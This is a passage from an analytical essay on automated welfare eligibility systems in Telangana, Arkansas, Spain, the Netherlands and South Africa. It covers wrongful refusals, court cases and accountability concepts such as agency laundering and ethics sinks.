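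The mistake in Bee's case was the link between the car register's entry for Syed Hyder Ali and the ration records for Syed Ali. Both records may have been accurate. Bee could not solve the problem by correcting an outdated entry about herself, as Marta, the applicant for a rent grant, could have. To disprove the link, she had to find out which car the authorities meant and who owned it. She did this with the help of ASEEM, a local non-profit organisation.

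The officials then agreed that the match was wrong but still refused the card, saying the family's income was too high. According to the Pulitzer Center investigation, that was also untrue. The income figure may have come from the same false match, but the officials did not explain it.

### What the official could have done

Officials could still make home visits. The state's instructions required them to check the software's finding before making their own decision, and then either to follow it or to give reasons and evidence against it. The official who handled Bee's application could have gone to her house, asked about the car and compared the registered owner's address with hers, but Bee told the reporters that nobody had visited.

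Officials had to justify their decision only if they disagreed with the software, and then they had to argue against a match without being able to inspect how it was made. It is also hard to prove that a family has no car, because an empty yard shows only that no car is there today. The best evidence was the car's registration record, which the software had already used. The extra "Hyder" should have made officials suspicious if they could see the two records side by side, but they had little to question if they saw only "owns a four-wheeler".

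They also had very little time. In June 2021, the state set out to clear about 497,000 pending applications in roughly a week, as Telangana Today's *Telangana govt to begin processing of pending ration card applications* (2021) reported. That is about 71,000 a day. A revenue inspector was supposed to verify each applicant's details, a more senior official to check them, and a district officer to receive the recommendation. It isn't clear whether Bee's application was part of this drive, but her refusal came in the same year. With that workload, officials had a good reason to accept the software's finding even if they doubted it. (Experiments with hospital beds, described later, examine how far people defer to software in general.)

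Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires someone who understands both the system and their own responsibility for its effects. The inspectors were responsible for the system's effects but did not understand how it worked. S. Q. Masood, the ASEEM activist who took the cancellations to court, said people used to get answers from local officials, but "now the officials just don't know".

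### How many refusals were the software's fault

Between 2014 and 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. Samagra Vedika cannot have caused all of this, because it did not exist until 2016 and was only on trial in the food scheme that year. The false match explains why officials refused Bee in 2021, but nobody has shown that it also led them to cancel her card in 2016.

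In court, the parties also disagreed about the cause of the cancellations. Masood's lawyer blamed a computer algorithm and incorrectly entered Aadhaar numbers, which are India's biometric identity numbers. The state's lawyer said the cancellations were part of a nationwide exercise. Deccan Herald reported that the authorities cancelled 2.1 million cards after considering 17 parameters. A household could therefore have lost its card because of a false match, a mistyped identity number or a correct finding that it earned too much. No published count separates these causes.

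Direct evidence of false matches covers far fewer people. Masood's petition listed about ten wrongful exclusions. Reporters visited three of the families and confirmed that Samagra Vedika had tagged them wrongly. One was the family of Maher Bee. Officials had rejected her application for "possessing a four-wheeler", but her husband cannot drive because polio paralysed his left leg.

The state has said that the software links a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases, and that it has corrected most of these errors. Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in charge of information technology, told South First (*Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*, 2024) that the software filtered out spurious applications with an efficiency of up to 95%, compared with 84% before. He also said that the reporters had found only one wrongly excluded applicant, although their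 article described at least two.

Even if both percentages are right, many of the refusals could be wrong. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applicants own a car. The software correctly tags 95 of them, which is 95% efficiency in the most natural sense. It also tags 45 of the 900 applicants without a car, an error in 4.5% of all cases. Almost a third of the 140 people tagged would then have no car. The share of wrong refusals in Telangana could be much lower, but it can't be calculated from the state's two figures. The state hasn't published that share, which would be more informative.

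### The court order of 2022

Masood first went to the High Court of Telangana, which dismissed his case because the pandemic lockdown was over. He appealed to the Supreme Court of India. In *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), two judges ordered the state on 27 April to carry out field verification of all the cancelled cards, which they put at 1.9 million. The state also had to consider complaints from cardholders without undue delay, and its most senior civil servant had to report what checks, if any, officials had made before cancelling the cards. Chowdhury (2022) took the headline *'You Cannot Cancel Before Verification'* from the judges' view that verification should come first.

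The order did much to correct individual decisions but did not change the allocation rule. It attributed the cancellations to directives that the central government had issued in 2016, and did not mention an algorithm. It did not require the state to disclose the matching threshold, test the software or stop using it. An official who visited Bismillah Bee could restore her card without anyone finding out how many other families the software had wrongly matched to a stranger's car.

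By July 2022, the state had received 491,899 applications for verification, equal to about a quarter of the cancelled cards. It had processed 205,734 of them and approved 15,471, or 7.5%. The Pulitzer Center investigation concludes that at least 7.5% of the cards were wrongfully rejected, but the approval rate doesn't establish that. The true share could be lower, because households that knew they were eligible were probably more likely to apply, and some may have become eligible only after losing their card, for example through a job loss. It could also be higher, because people who had never received notice may not have known that they could apply, and the state was checking its own earlier decisions. The approvals do show that more than 15,000 households that had lost their cards were entitled to one when the state reviewed their cases.

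Winning in court did not immediately bring food either. In November 2023, the High Court found Maher Bee eligible for a card when the state next issued them. It reached the same conclusion about one other woman, according to The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*. Bismillah Bee was still waiting in January 2024.

That month, the state was accepting applications for new cards and, South First reported, checking them with Samagra Vedika. It later announced that teams would also visit homes to look for vehicles and check electricity bills (The Siasat Daily, *Telangana to verify new ration card applications door-to-door*). By August 2026, it had issued more than 1.6 million new cards in about 19 months, according to Hindustan Times' *Telangana CM Reddy launches smart ration cards for 10.5 million families*. The total doesn't show how many went to households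 that had wrongly lost an earlier card.

The state's longer-term plans rely less on officials. In May 2026, the chief minister, A. Revanth Reddy, ordered a single welfare card based on what he called the first AI system for profiling beneficiaries from every angle, although Samagra Vedika had been promoted for a decade as offering a "360-degree view". He wanted the new system to "minimise human interface", in the words of The New Indian Express' *Telangana CM Revanth Reddy directs officials to roll out 'unified welfare card'*. He suggested, for example, linking death certificates automatically to the pensions database. Rebelo (2025), in *How to hold algorithms accountable in India*, describes how a similar database in the state of Haryana marked living people as dead and cut off their benefits. If no official has to confirm a match before a pension stops, the pensioner may be the first to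 notice a mistake.

### Agency laundering

When Bee's officials conceded that the algorithm had made an error, they were describing what had happened, but they were also naming a culprit that could not answer for it. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, call one form of this agency laundering. The term comes from money laundering, in which criminals mix illegal cash with legitimate income to hide its source. Someone launders her agency when she hides her own part in a decision behind a technology, a procedure or another person. All of these conditions must hold:

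1. she is morally responsible for the matter;
2. she gives something or somebody else a causal role in it;
3. she presents that thing or person as neutral, reliable or otherwise fit for the role;
4. this obscures how much of the result is her own doing;
5. as a result, she does not properly account for something she is responsible for.

In their simplest example, which involves no computer, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject, so she appoints a committee that she knows will abolish it. When colleagues complain, she refers them to the committee. She would not be laundering her agency if she had appointed the committee because she believed in sharing decisions, even if she could guess the result. She would then have delegated the decision openly, and her colleagues could hold her to account for delegating it.

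Telangana can argue that it resembles the second department head. Ranjan says the old system depended on officials' discretion, which was opaque, open to misuse and led to corruption, whereas Samagra Vedika is transparent and accountable. He also says that several departments have tested it and found it very accurate, and that field checks improve the results further. India's welfare schemes do have a long history of officials diverting subsidies and claimants lying about their circumstances. Rubel and colleagues allow for this kind of defence. An agency that adopts software to curb arbitrary human judgement, and acknowledges its flaws, is accountable for adopting it but has not hidden that choice.

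The defence works for the decision to use Samagra Vedika, which the state has always promoted openly, but not for the refusals. The state claimed that the software "never misses the right match", but it refused a request under India's Right to Information Act for the source code and data formats, saying that the company had rights over them. The act allows officials to release even trade secrets if the public interest is great enough, and Amnesty International found that they had not considered whether it was. Families who lost their cards without notice could not ask why, and families who did ask learned only what the software had found. All five conditions seem to hold here, whether or not anyone in the government meant to avoid blame. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether laundering has to be intentional, though their definition seems to allow for unintentional laundering.

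The anti-corruption argument also doesn't address dealers who siphon off rice from the ration scheme. Maher Bee buys that rice at about three times the official price, and checking whether her husband owns a car does nothing to stop the dealers. Divij Joshi, a lawyer who worked on the investigation, told Rebelo that technology had not removed the middlemen from welfare. Enrolment agents and service-centre staff now stand between people and their benefits.

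Posidex fits the definition less well. The company has no authority over food cards, though it is responsible for how well its product works. It declined to be interviewed and did not reply to Amnesty International. That is a failure to account for its product, but it does not shift the blame to a machine. Posidex may have contributed to the laundering mainly through its commercial rights, which gave the state a reason to say nothing. Researchers working with Amnesty International tried to test the company's general matching product themselves, using invented records, but could not afford to buy it. Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024) argues that buying such systems from private companies lets both sides escape accountability. Masood's experience supports this. The food department told him that the technology department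 was doing the work, and when he visited the company to ask how accurate the software was, he did not get a satisfactory answer.

The local official is the hardest to judge. She had the power to depart from the finding, and if she suspected a mistake but cited the software to avoid a visit, she was laundering her agency. But responsibility also requires access to the relevant facts. If she saw only a tag and had a few minutes for each family, she may have had too little agency to be accused of laundering it.

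The state could even use the inspector to launder its agency by shifting responsibility onto her. Rubel and colleagues warn that a human in the loop can be used this way, just as a machine can. They cite Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure of the larger system, as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. When Ranjan defends the software's accuracy by pointing to field checks, he makes the inspector responsible for catching false matches. The inspector can in turn blame the software, so Bee has nobody to argue with about the decision.

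Rubel and colleagues contrast such cases with a criminal court in Wisconsin, where a judge consulted a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending. Wisconsin's supreme court accepted this because the judge had given independent reasons for the sentence. In Telangana, officials needed reasons only if they disagreed with the software. If they had needed their own reason for every refusal, such as what they had seen at the house or whose name was on the car's registration, somebody would have had to look into Bee's case before turning her down. Telangana would also have had to allow them much more than a week for half a million applications.

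## Care hours in Arkansas and electricity discounts in Spain: seeing the rule

Bismillah Bee could not find out how Telangana's software had linked her husband to another man's car, because the state kept the matching rule secret. Publishing such rules would remove only one of the obstacles to controlling them. In Arkansas, lawyers were able to read the 16-page rule that decided how many hours of help disabled people received at home each week, but the officials in charge of it testified that they could not explain it. In Spain, a foundation asked for the source code of a program that was refusing people a discount on their electricity bills.

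### From the nurse to the algorithm

ARChoices, a programme of the Arkansas Department of Human Services, pays for attendants who help older and disabled people with tasks such as dressing and bathing, so they can stay out of nursing homes. It is part of Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. The federal government pays 70% of the cost and must approve how the programme works. The department estimated that care cost an average of $18,170 a year for each recipient, compared with $50,100 for someone in an institution. These figures come from Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a 2017 leaflet by the lawyers who took the department to court.

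Throughout, a nurse visited the applicant and asked the questions, but her part in the decision changed:

| Period | Questions | Who set the weekly hours |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2013 | 30 | the nurse |
| 2013 to 2015 | more than 280 | the nurse |
| From 2016 | more than 280 | an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs) |

The nurse rated how much help the person needed with each of many daily tasks, from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent). The algorithm combined these scores with other information, such as diagnoses, treatments and pressure sores, to put the person in one of 23 groups. The department had chosen a fixed number of care hours for each group.

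Suppose a nurse wasn't sure whether a man needed "limited" help to get out of bed (a 3) or "extensive" help (a 4). Under the old system, the exact word mattered little because she set his hours herself after seeing him try. Under RUGs, the lower score might move him to another group and reduce his weekly hours, or it might change nothing, and she couldn't tell which. Her scoring could still affect his hours, but she couldn't use it to influence them deliberately.

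According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, federal officials approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would start using an objective tool. Two people with the same needs ought to get the same help, but under the old system that depended on whether their nurses thought alike. A fixed table guarantees equal hours to people with the same answers, but not to people with the same needs, because even 280 questions may miss something a nurse would notice in the person's home.

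### Who lost hours

A review by the department in May 2016 found that 47% of recipients, about 4,000 people, had lost hours. The department told the court that it did not regularly keep such figures, and it provided none on how much people had lost or others had gained. The new maximum was 81 hours a week, up from 56 for disabled adults under 65, but by September 2016 nobody had qualified for it. In November only 158 people were in the group that received 46 hours.

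About 100 people came to Legal Aid for help within a year. Most of them had been getting 40 hours of care or more and had lost between 20% and 60% of it. The lawyers concluded that the most disabled people had received the largest cuts. They may be right, but people who have lost a lot of help are also the most likely to call a lawyer. Only the department could have settled the question, and it hadn't collected the numbers.

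One of the recipients was Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy. In a federal case, Judge Marshall recorded that the department had cut the care it approved for him and for Ethel Jacobs, who has Alzheimer's disease. In January 2017 Ledgerwood and six others also sued in state court. They alleged that the algorithm had reduced their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. A cut of that size would reduce the old maximum of 56 hours a week to about 32, or from eight hours a day to about four and a half. People who need help to eat or use the toilet cannot put those things off until the attendant's next visit.

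### What nobody could explain

Craig Cloud, who directed the division in charge of ARChoices, and senior members of his staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it. The nurses didn't know how it worked either. This account comes from Legal Aid's summary of the testimony. Legal Aid was not neutral, but its summary fits what happened when someone checked the results.

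The department had hired a software company to turn the algorithm into a program. During a federal trial in 2016, that program and the founder of the RUGs system produced different results for the same client. Either one of the results was wrong, or they came from different versions of the rule. Someone who had read and understood all 16 pages might therefore still have failed to predict what the program would do, although a single discrepancy doesn't show how many other people got the wrong hours.

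Anyone could read the number of hours the rule gave each group, and these numbers mattered more to recipients than anything else in the rule. But the department admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it had used to set them. If a group got 30 hours, nobody could check whether the evidence had supported 30 or 40.

No one here clearly met Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition. The founder of RUGs presumably understood the grouping method but had no responsibility for care in Arkansas, while Cloud had that responsibility but did not understand the method. A department can fix this by hiring an expert to explain the method, but an expert could not recover the lost data.

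### What the courts ordered

A recipient could challenge her own hours before a hearing officer. If she appealed within ten days, she kept her old hours until the hearing, but if she lost, she would owe the department for the extra care. Legal Aid advised people to describe what they would have to go without, such as baths, meals or medical appointments. If the department's notice had not explained the cut, Legal Aid advised them to begin by objecting that they did not know what they had to prove. A recipient who won kept her former hours, but the algorithm did not change for everyone else.

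Ledgerwood and the other plaintiffs challenged the rule itself, arguing that the department had not told the public what it was about to do. In February 2017 the state court stopped the department from reassessing the seven plaintiffs and reducing their hours, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order later in the year. On 14 May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using RUGs for anyone until it had properly adopted the rule. He found that the official notice had not mentioned the specific nature and significance of the change. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reported that the department responded by proposing an emergency rule, which a legislative body approved that same week.

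The emergency rule contained the same algorithm. State law normally requires 30 days' notice and a chance for the public to comment, but an agency can skip both if it finds an imminent danger to public health, safety or welfare. The official who signed the finding of danger testified that she knew of no facts to support it. Griffen called the result "a manufactured emergency, emergency by design", suspended the rule and held the department in contempt.

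In 2019 the state's Supreme Court reversed the finding of contempt. Justice Shawn Womack wrote for the majority that Griffen had barred the algorithm "unless or until it is properly promulgated", and that the emergency procedure was one lawful way to do that. Chief Justice Kemp (2019), dissenting in *Ark. Dep't of Human Servs. v. Ledgerwood*, argued that the department had gone to the legislature to get around an order that Griffen issued because the department had changed the rule without telling people. Womack's reading is closer to the order's wording, but Kemp's better fits its purpose. By then the outcome no longer affected anybody's care, because the department had adopted a final rule and Griffen's court had lifted the ban. The appeal in Supreme Court of Arkansas' *DEPT. OF HUMAN SERVICES v. LEDGERWOOD* (2019) therefore concerned an injunction that no longer existed.

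The plaintiffs won the state case because the department had not given proper notice. Griffen did not decide how many hours of care a person with cerebral palsy needs or require the department to employ someone who understood the algorithm. His order still had practical value, since proper notice in 2015 would have let recipients object before they lost anything, but a department can give proper notice of a rule without knowing whether it works.

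Griffen also made the department publish how many people nurses had assessed each month before 2016, and how many the department had failed to assess during the lawsuit. These figures were relevant to the claim that the department could not manage without the algorithm. A recipient could not use them to compare the groups' hours with what people needed.

The state may not have been able to give the decision back to the nurses. A deputy director of the department testified in May 2018 that he knew of no explicit language preventing nurses from allocating hours. But a federal Medicaid official wrote in an email, quoted by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, that the federal agency "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", so the state could not use it. The nurses, who had the most direct knowledge of each recipient, had lost the decision partly because the federal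 government, which paid most of the bill, did not trust their judgement to be uniform.

### A program that applies the law

BOSCO, the Spanish program, uses a simpler kind of rule to decide who is eligible for a discount on electricity bills. It affects the price of power, not whether a home has any. Civio, a foundation that investigates public bodies, found that the program was turning down people who qualified and asked for its source code, the instructions as programmers write them.

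An outsider can find errors of this sort because the law sets the conditions for the discount. Suppose a law grants the discount to households with an income of up to €12,000, and a programmer writes "less than 12,000". The program would refuse a household with exactly €12,000, and anyone who compared it with the law could see the error. Arkansas had a table of hours for each group, but the state could no longer show what those hours were supposed to match. A reader could check whether the program had followed the table but had no way to check the table itself.

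Testing the program on invented applicants can also reveal such errors, but only if a tester thinks to try a household with exactly €12,000. Someone who reads the code sees the condition that applies to every household. But the code contains no applicants' records, so reading it would not have helped Marta, whom her city refused because of a job she no longer had. Reading the code also doesn't prove that the government's computers are running that version.

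### Three tests for a bureaucracy

Schmitz and Bryson offer a way to judge such systems without reading their code. They worry about ethics sinks, which are responsibility gaps that people overlook because they hold something unsuitable, such as a computer program, responsible for the harm. Unlike the agency laundering described in the Telangana case, which a person or an institution carries out, an ethics sink results from how an organisation is arranged, so it can arise even if everyone in the organisation is honest.

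To prevent this, they ask three things of a public body:

1. Keep clear and just lines of accountability that end with human beings.
2. Make sure that staff can verify that the system works correctly.
3. Introduce AI only where it does not damage the body's legitimacy or its stewardship.

They have AI in mind, but they also apply the first test to other computer systems, suppliers and consultants. The test is therefore relevant to RUGs and BOSCO, which apply rules that people wrote.

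A named official passes the first test only if they have room to decide and penalties can influence them. An Arkansas nurse would have been a moral crumple zone if the department had blamed her for hours she could not set. Cloud and his superiors had authority and a clear enough line of accountability to elected politicians, but this did little for the recipients in practice, since an official who doesn't understand a rule can only answer for having adopted it. For BOSCO, the lawmakers answer for the conditions of the discount, but not for a mistake in translating them into code. On Schmitz and Bryson's view, the public body that uses the program must answer for such a mistake, even if a contractor made it.

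The second test requires staff to be able to judge whether a system's results are right, even if they don't understand how it works inside. Schmitz and Bryson give the example of software that highlights the points on which two documents disagree. Even if nobody can trace how it found them, anyone can check them by reading the documents. The most quoted fact about Arkansas is that no official could explain the algorithm, but by this standard the department's failure to check the results was worse. It could have sent nurses back to a sample of recipients to see whether the hours were enough to keep them fed and clean. It could also have counted each month how many recipients had lost hours and how many hours they had lost. It did neither routinely, and the nurses who saw the results first-hand could no longer change them.

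Schmitz and Bryson are probably too confident, though, that such checking is always feasible in a bureaucracy whose laws and decisions people can read. It is feasible for BOSCO, because an official with the law and an applicant's papers can work out the correct answer. But two experienced nurses might disagree about whether a woman needs 30 or 38 hours of care. Staff could still recognise that 15 was far too few. The framework allows for verification within a range the organisation sets in advance, but somebody has to choose that range.

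Legitimacy in the third test means faithfully carrying out what elected representatives have decided. Stewardship means keeping public institutions able to serve people over the long term. Arkansas damaged its legitimacy when it changed the rule without proper notice. A program that refuses a discount the law grants damages legitimacy even more directly. Losing the data behind the care hours was a failure of stewardship, because later officials could not learn from the data or correct it.

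The removal of the nurses' discretion is harder to judge. Schmitz and Bryson think differences in outlook among officials make institutions more stable, and a nurse who thought a patient's hours were dangerously low could once have raised them. But the same differences between nurses gave people with equal needs unequal hours, which is a poor way to carry out a law meant for everyone. Schmitz and Bryson accept that the two aims can conflict, but reply that most public bodies are inefficient enough to improve on one without losing on the other. Arkansas could have let nurses change the algorithm's figure if they gave a written reason and a colleague reviewed it. That would have kept most of the consistency, though the federal agency's email suggests it would have rejected even this.

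### What an algorithm register leaves out

A public body could pass all three tests on paper but fail them in practice. Several governments now keep algorithm registers, which are public lists describing the systems they use, and these descriptions can make a system look better supervised than it is. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines one entry in the register of an unnamed Dutch city. The entry describes Avola, a program that turns the law on welfare benefits into rules and advises caseworkers on whether an applicant is eligible. It covers the databases and legal articles involved, how to complain, and the caseworker's power to make the final decision.

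The researchers interviewed four members of the city's staff and held workshops with two of them, two people from the municipal ombudsman (an office that mediates between residents and the city) and two from civil society organisations. The participants mapped everyone and everything that affected a decision, starting with what the register disclosed. A participant from a civil society organisation pointed out that the entry stressed the caseworker's role but could not convey the conditions in which she decided. She might have little time, and if she disagreed with Avola, she might have to write a justification for quality-control staff to examine. Similarly, the inspectors in Telangana had to give reasons only when they disagreed with the software, yet a register entry could truthfully have described them as the people who made the decisions.

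De Troya and colleagues used the maps in a safety engineering method that starts with a loss, such as a wrongful refusal, and works out how each safeguard might fail to prevent it. In one of their scenarios, a government record is out of date. The caseworker trusts Avola because it "implements the law", so she misses the error and refuses the applicant. He complains, and the city deals with his complaint without checking whether others had the same problem. The ombudsman then asks how the city tested the program, and finds only a statement that the city carried out "legal tests". Anyone who then considers going to court has no evidence to bring.

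This sequence could happen, but the researchers did not observe caseworkers or interview applicants, and they found no evidence in the city's documents that Avola had violated anyone's rights. Eight participants are also too few to establish how other cities' registers perform. The researchers did read the city's internal assessment of how Avola affects fundamental rights, which the public could not see. The register entry confirmed only that the city had done one. In response to a question about how it measured Avola's errors, the city wrote that errors happen, but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. Without a number, the city cannot know that the errors are marginal. One staff member attributed such gaps to a lack of expertise or resources, which is believable and would be just as true of many public bodies with longer registers.

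Registers can still be useful. De Troya and colleagues cite earlier research which found that compiling one makes an organisation take stock of its systems and their risks. They also suggest that registers should be written for expert readers, such as ombudsmen, journalists and campaigners, who can use technical detail on behalf of people who lack the time and training. The ombudsman's staff were less enthusiastic. One said that the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power", and that their own work began with what had happened to a person rather than with how a system was put together.

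### Testing a decision

Even a complete entry would describe only the general rule, but a person who has lost hours of care needs to know whether it was applied correctly to her. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) distinguishes explaining a decision from giving people the means to contest it. Someone told that her score was 0.73 has a kind of explanation, but she can't check the score or find out what would have changed it.

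Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 19 countries. In the disputes that had ended, people who obtained at least some evidence about the system won 101 out of 109, and people who obtained none won one out of 11. The contrast is too large to take at face value, because lawyers prefer to bring strong cases, a single researcher classified all the disputes, and the group without evidence is tiny. Stewart accepts that the figures don't show that access to evidence caused the wins. They do suggest that very few people win without it.

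The remedy Stewart proposes is a right to rerun the decision with different facts. An Arkansas recipient could change her score for eating from 3 to 4 and see whether her hours rose. If they jumped by ten, she would know which of the nurse's answers to dispute, and the software company would not have had to reveal its code. The founder of RUGs did something similar at the federal trial when he worked out a client's result independently, and that exposed a discrepancy which the department had not reported. (One drawback is that people could also learn which answers bring more hours. A nurse who sees them in person limits how far they can exaggerate.)

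Reruns would show a recipient how the rule treats a case, but she would still need a forum in which to use what she had learned and a standard to argue from. According to Stewart, a challenge can fail for lack of a forum, clear criteria for success, or a real remedy. Arkansas had hearings, and a recipient who won got her hours back. But she had no standard to argue from, because the original data was gone and nobody could tell her what the right number of hours would have been.

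The department has moved towards publishing more of its method. Its proposed revision of the *Personal Care and Arkansas Independent Assessment Provider Manuals* adds sections on how assessments sort people in ARChoices into tiers, to "clarify and detail current practices". Recipients and their lawyers could use such a manual to check a decision against the rule. To judge the rule itself, they would also need to know how many people in each tier go without meals or end up in a nursing home, information the department would have to collect.

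## Cash grants in South Africa: decisions without an official

The nurses in Arkansas could no longer set care hours, but they still met the people who needed care. In South Africa, software checks applicants for a cash grant, and no official has to look at an application before it is refused. In January 2025 a High Court judge found much of this procedure unconstitutional. He did not order that a person decide each application, and the campaigners who brought the case had not asked him to.

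### How the vetting works

The government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the pandemic, for unemployed adults aged 18 to 59. It paid R350 a month at first and has paid R370 (about $23) since April 2024. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) runs it. In April 2022 the government moved the grant from disaster law to ordinary social assistance law and tightened the rules. Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, describes the procedure that resulted:

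1. The applicant has to apply online, although people can apply for other grants at an office. She declares that she lacks means and says how much money she received in the past month, including gifts.
2. SASSA checks her against government databases, such as those for tax, student aid and unemployment insurance, for signs of income.
3. SASSA checks with her bank how much money came into her account that month. If it was more than R624, she doesn't qualify.
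4. If the databases and the bank disagree, the bank's information prevails.
5. She has 90 days to appeal, again online, and may not submit any new evidence.

Nomsa, an invented applicant, has no job or regular income. When her aunt dies, relatives pay R4,000 into Nomsa's account for the funeral, and she spends it all within a week. She then applies for the grant. The bank check shows deposits of more than six times the permitted amount, and her application is refused. The example is based on a scenario that two lawyers, Busisiwe Kamolane-Kgadima and Blossom Matizirofa, described in Daily Maverick. They point out that a deposit can also be a loan, a payment from a savings club or money for a relative who has no account.

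The campaigners told the court that the bank check had other faults too. It counted money twice when one member of a household passed it to another, and it ignored the ups and downs of casual earnings. (Australia's Robodebt scheme made the opposite mistake with casual earnings, by spreading a year's income evenly over every fortnight.)

Both sides accepted that the government databases were unreliable because nobody updates them regularly. The campaigners cited an October 2021 research report, which found that the unemployment data was one to two years old. It estimated that the checks wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible claimants, or about 35%. At the appeal hearing in 2026, the campaigners put the error rate at 33% and said that 99% of appeals failed (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). Appeals could fail that often because nearly all the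 refusals were right, or because appellants can't submit new evidence to show that a refusal was wrong.

### Automation, the income limit and the budget

The government estimated that 18.3 million people were poor enough for the grant. How many received it at first is less clear. Mark Gaffley, a legal scholar who works for an organisation that joined the case, wrote in an explainer on allAfrica that the number fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. Twala also says that more than 16 million people benefited in the early stages, but his monthly figures give a better basis for comparison:

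| Month | Applications | Approvals | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 15.8 million | 10.9 million | 69% |
| April 2022 | 8.1 million | 5.6 million | 69% |
| March 2023 | 14 million | 8.3 million | 59% |

Several rules changed together in April 2022. Online applications became compulsory, the bank check became decisive, and the income limit fell to R350 from R595, which had applied only on appeal. Approvals dropped by almost half because applications did too; the share that the software refused did not rise. Some people had no smartphone, and others may have known that they earned too much. Many may not have reapplied yet, since the new regulations appeared only on 22 April and seem to have required everyone to apply again.

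By March 2023 most of the applicants had come back, but SASSA approved a smaller share of them, even though the government had raised the limit to R624 after another lawsuit. This is consistent with the bank check turning more people away, but doesn't prove it, because the 2023 applicants may have been better off than those a year earlier.

Some people were also excluded for reasons other than the software. In 2023 the official food poverty line, the income a person needs to buy enough food, was R760 a month. A man who earned R700 was below that line but above the R624 limit, so a human official applying the rule would have refused him too. People without internet access could not apply at all, and campaigners estimated that they made up about 14% of those eligible, according to SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026). Payment failures left 10% to 15% of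 approved applicants without their money each month. The vetting itself caused refusals based on outdated records and cases like Nomsa's, although in her case the software was applying a definition of income that people had chosen.

The budget was also too small to pay everyone who qualified. Parliament provided R33.6 billion for 2024/25, enough to pay about 7.6 million people R370 a month. Paying all 18.3 million eligible people would have cost R81 billion. In Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026), Kelle Howson, a researcher at the Institute for Economic Justice, one of the two groups that brought the case, says that the Treasury set the budget first and that the barriers came afterwards, to keep the number of recipients within it. Perfectly accurate vetting would not have closed the funding gap. If everyone eligible had applied, the government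 would have had to find more money, pay each person less or openly turn away more than ten million people who qualified.

### The judgment of January 2025

The institute and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, went to court in July 2023. The government replied that a grant on this scale needs protection against fraud and error, and that no other method could prove a person's income as reliably as the bank check. It said applicants without a smartphone could borrow one from a relative or their chief.

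Twala agreed that public money needs safeguards, and he saw nothing wrong with asking applicants how they supported themselves. But he found that the government was using the online-only rule and both checks to keep eligible people out and save money. SASSA's own reports, he noted, had called the bank check a blunt instrument. His order of 23 January 2025 made these changes:

- People may also apply at SASSA's offices.
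- "Income" means regular money from work, business or investments, and other support counts only if it is regular and the applicant has a legal right to it.
- The database checks and the bank check are invalid.
- Applicants may use new evidence on appeal. (The government had already conceded that the appeal was too narrow.)
- SASSA may not withhold the grant from approved applicants because the year's money has run out.
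- The R624 limit and the R370 payment are invalid, and the government must produce a plan to raise both.

He left the new amounts to the government, because he did not consider a court competent to set budgets.

If Twala is right about the purpose, people were in control of this system, and no responsibility gap arose. The vetting tracked hunger badly, but it tracked the Treasury's reasons closely because it kept the number of recipients within the budget, much as the software in Marta's city reliably stopped at 400 grants. The Treasury denies that it had this purpose.

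A weakness of the order is that, without the two checks, SASSA would have little to go on except what applicants say about themselves. The Treasury had warned that dropping the bank check would in effect give the grant to everyone, and Twala did not say what should replace that check. The campaigners had proposed a more cautious order, under which SASSA would report within six months on how it was repairing the check and ignore its results until the court was satisfied. That would still have allowed SASSA to use an automated check that worked.

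### The appeal

The government announced that it disagreed with the judgment and would appeal (Department of Social Development, *Social Development on Covid-19 Social Relief of Distress grant judgement*, 2025). Twala himself gave it permission to do so in March because the case was so complex and serious (Damons, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*, 2025).

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The finance minister told the judges that the state could not afford to do more, which was central to the government's argument (Nemakonde (2026), in *Sassa SRD grant*). The Treasury had earlier warned that a narrower definition of income would cost R60 billion a year, which Business Day (2025) described as nearly double what the grant cost at the time. Twala considered the cost estimates highly speculative. He gives the R60 billion in some places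 as an increase and in another as the new total. If it is the total, it would pay for grants to about 13.5 million people.

Jason Brickhill answered for the institute that the grant's budget had never been fully spent, and that a tight budget could not justify arbitrary exclusions (SABC News' *IEJ says SRD grant income assessment is exclusionary* (2026)). His second point seems right whatever the true cost. A shortage of money is a reason to pay less or help fewer people, but not to refuse Nomsa and accept an equally poor neighbour who had no funeral to arrange.

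The Global Center on AI Governance, where Gaffley works, joined the appeal as a friend of the court, an outside party that offers the judges its expertise. Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa's law centre represents it (Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (2026)). The Center argued that the state owes people a heightened duty of care when it automates welfare decisions. It also relied on section 71 of South Africa's data protection act, which, according to the two lawyers, limits purely automated decisions and guarantees human intervention and a clear explanation. The lawyers accept that automation makes handling millions of applications more efficient, and they do not object to it as such.

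As of 25 November 2026, the judges had still not ruled. The government had extended the grant to March 2028, but the department told Parliament it could not finalise its plan for a permanent basic income until the court ruled (Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

### Bearing the moral weight

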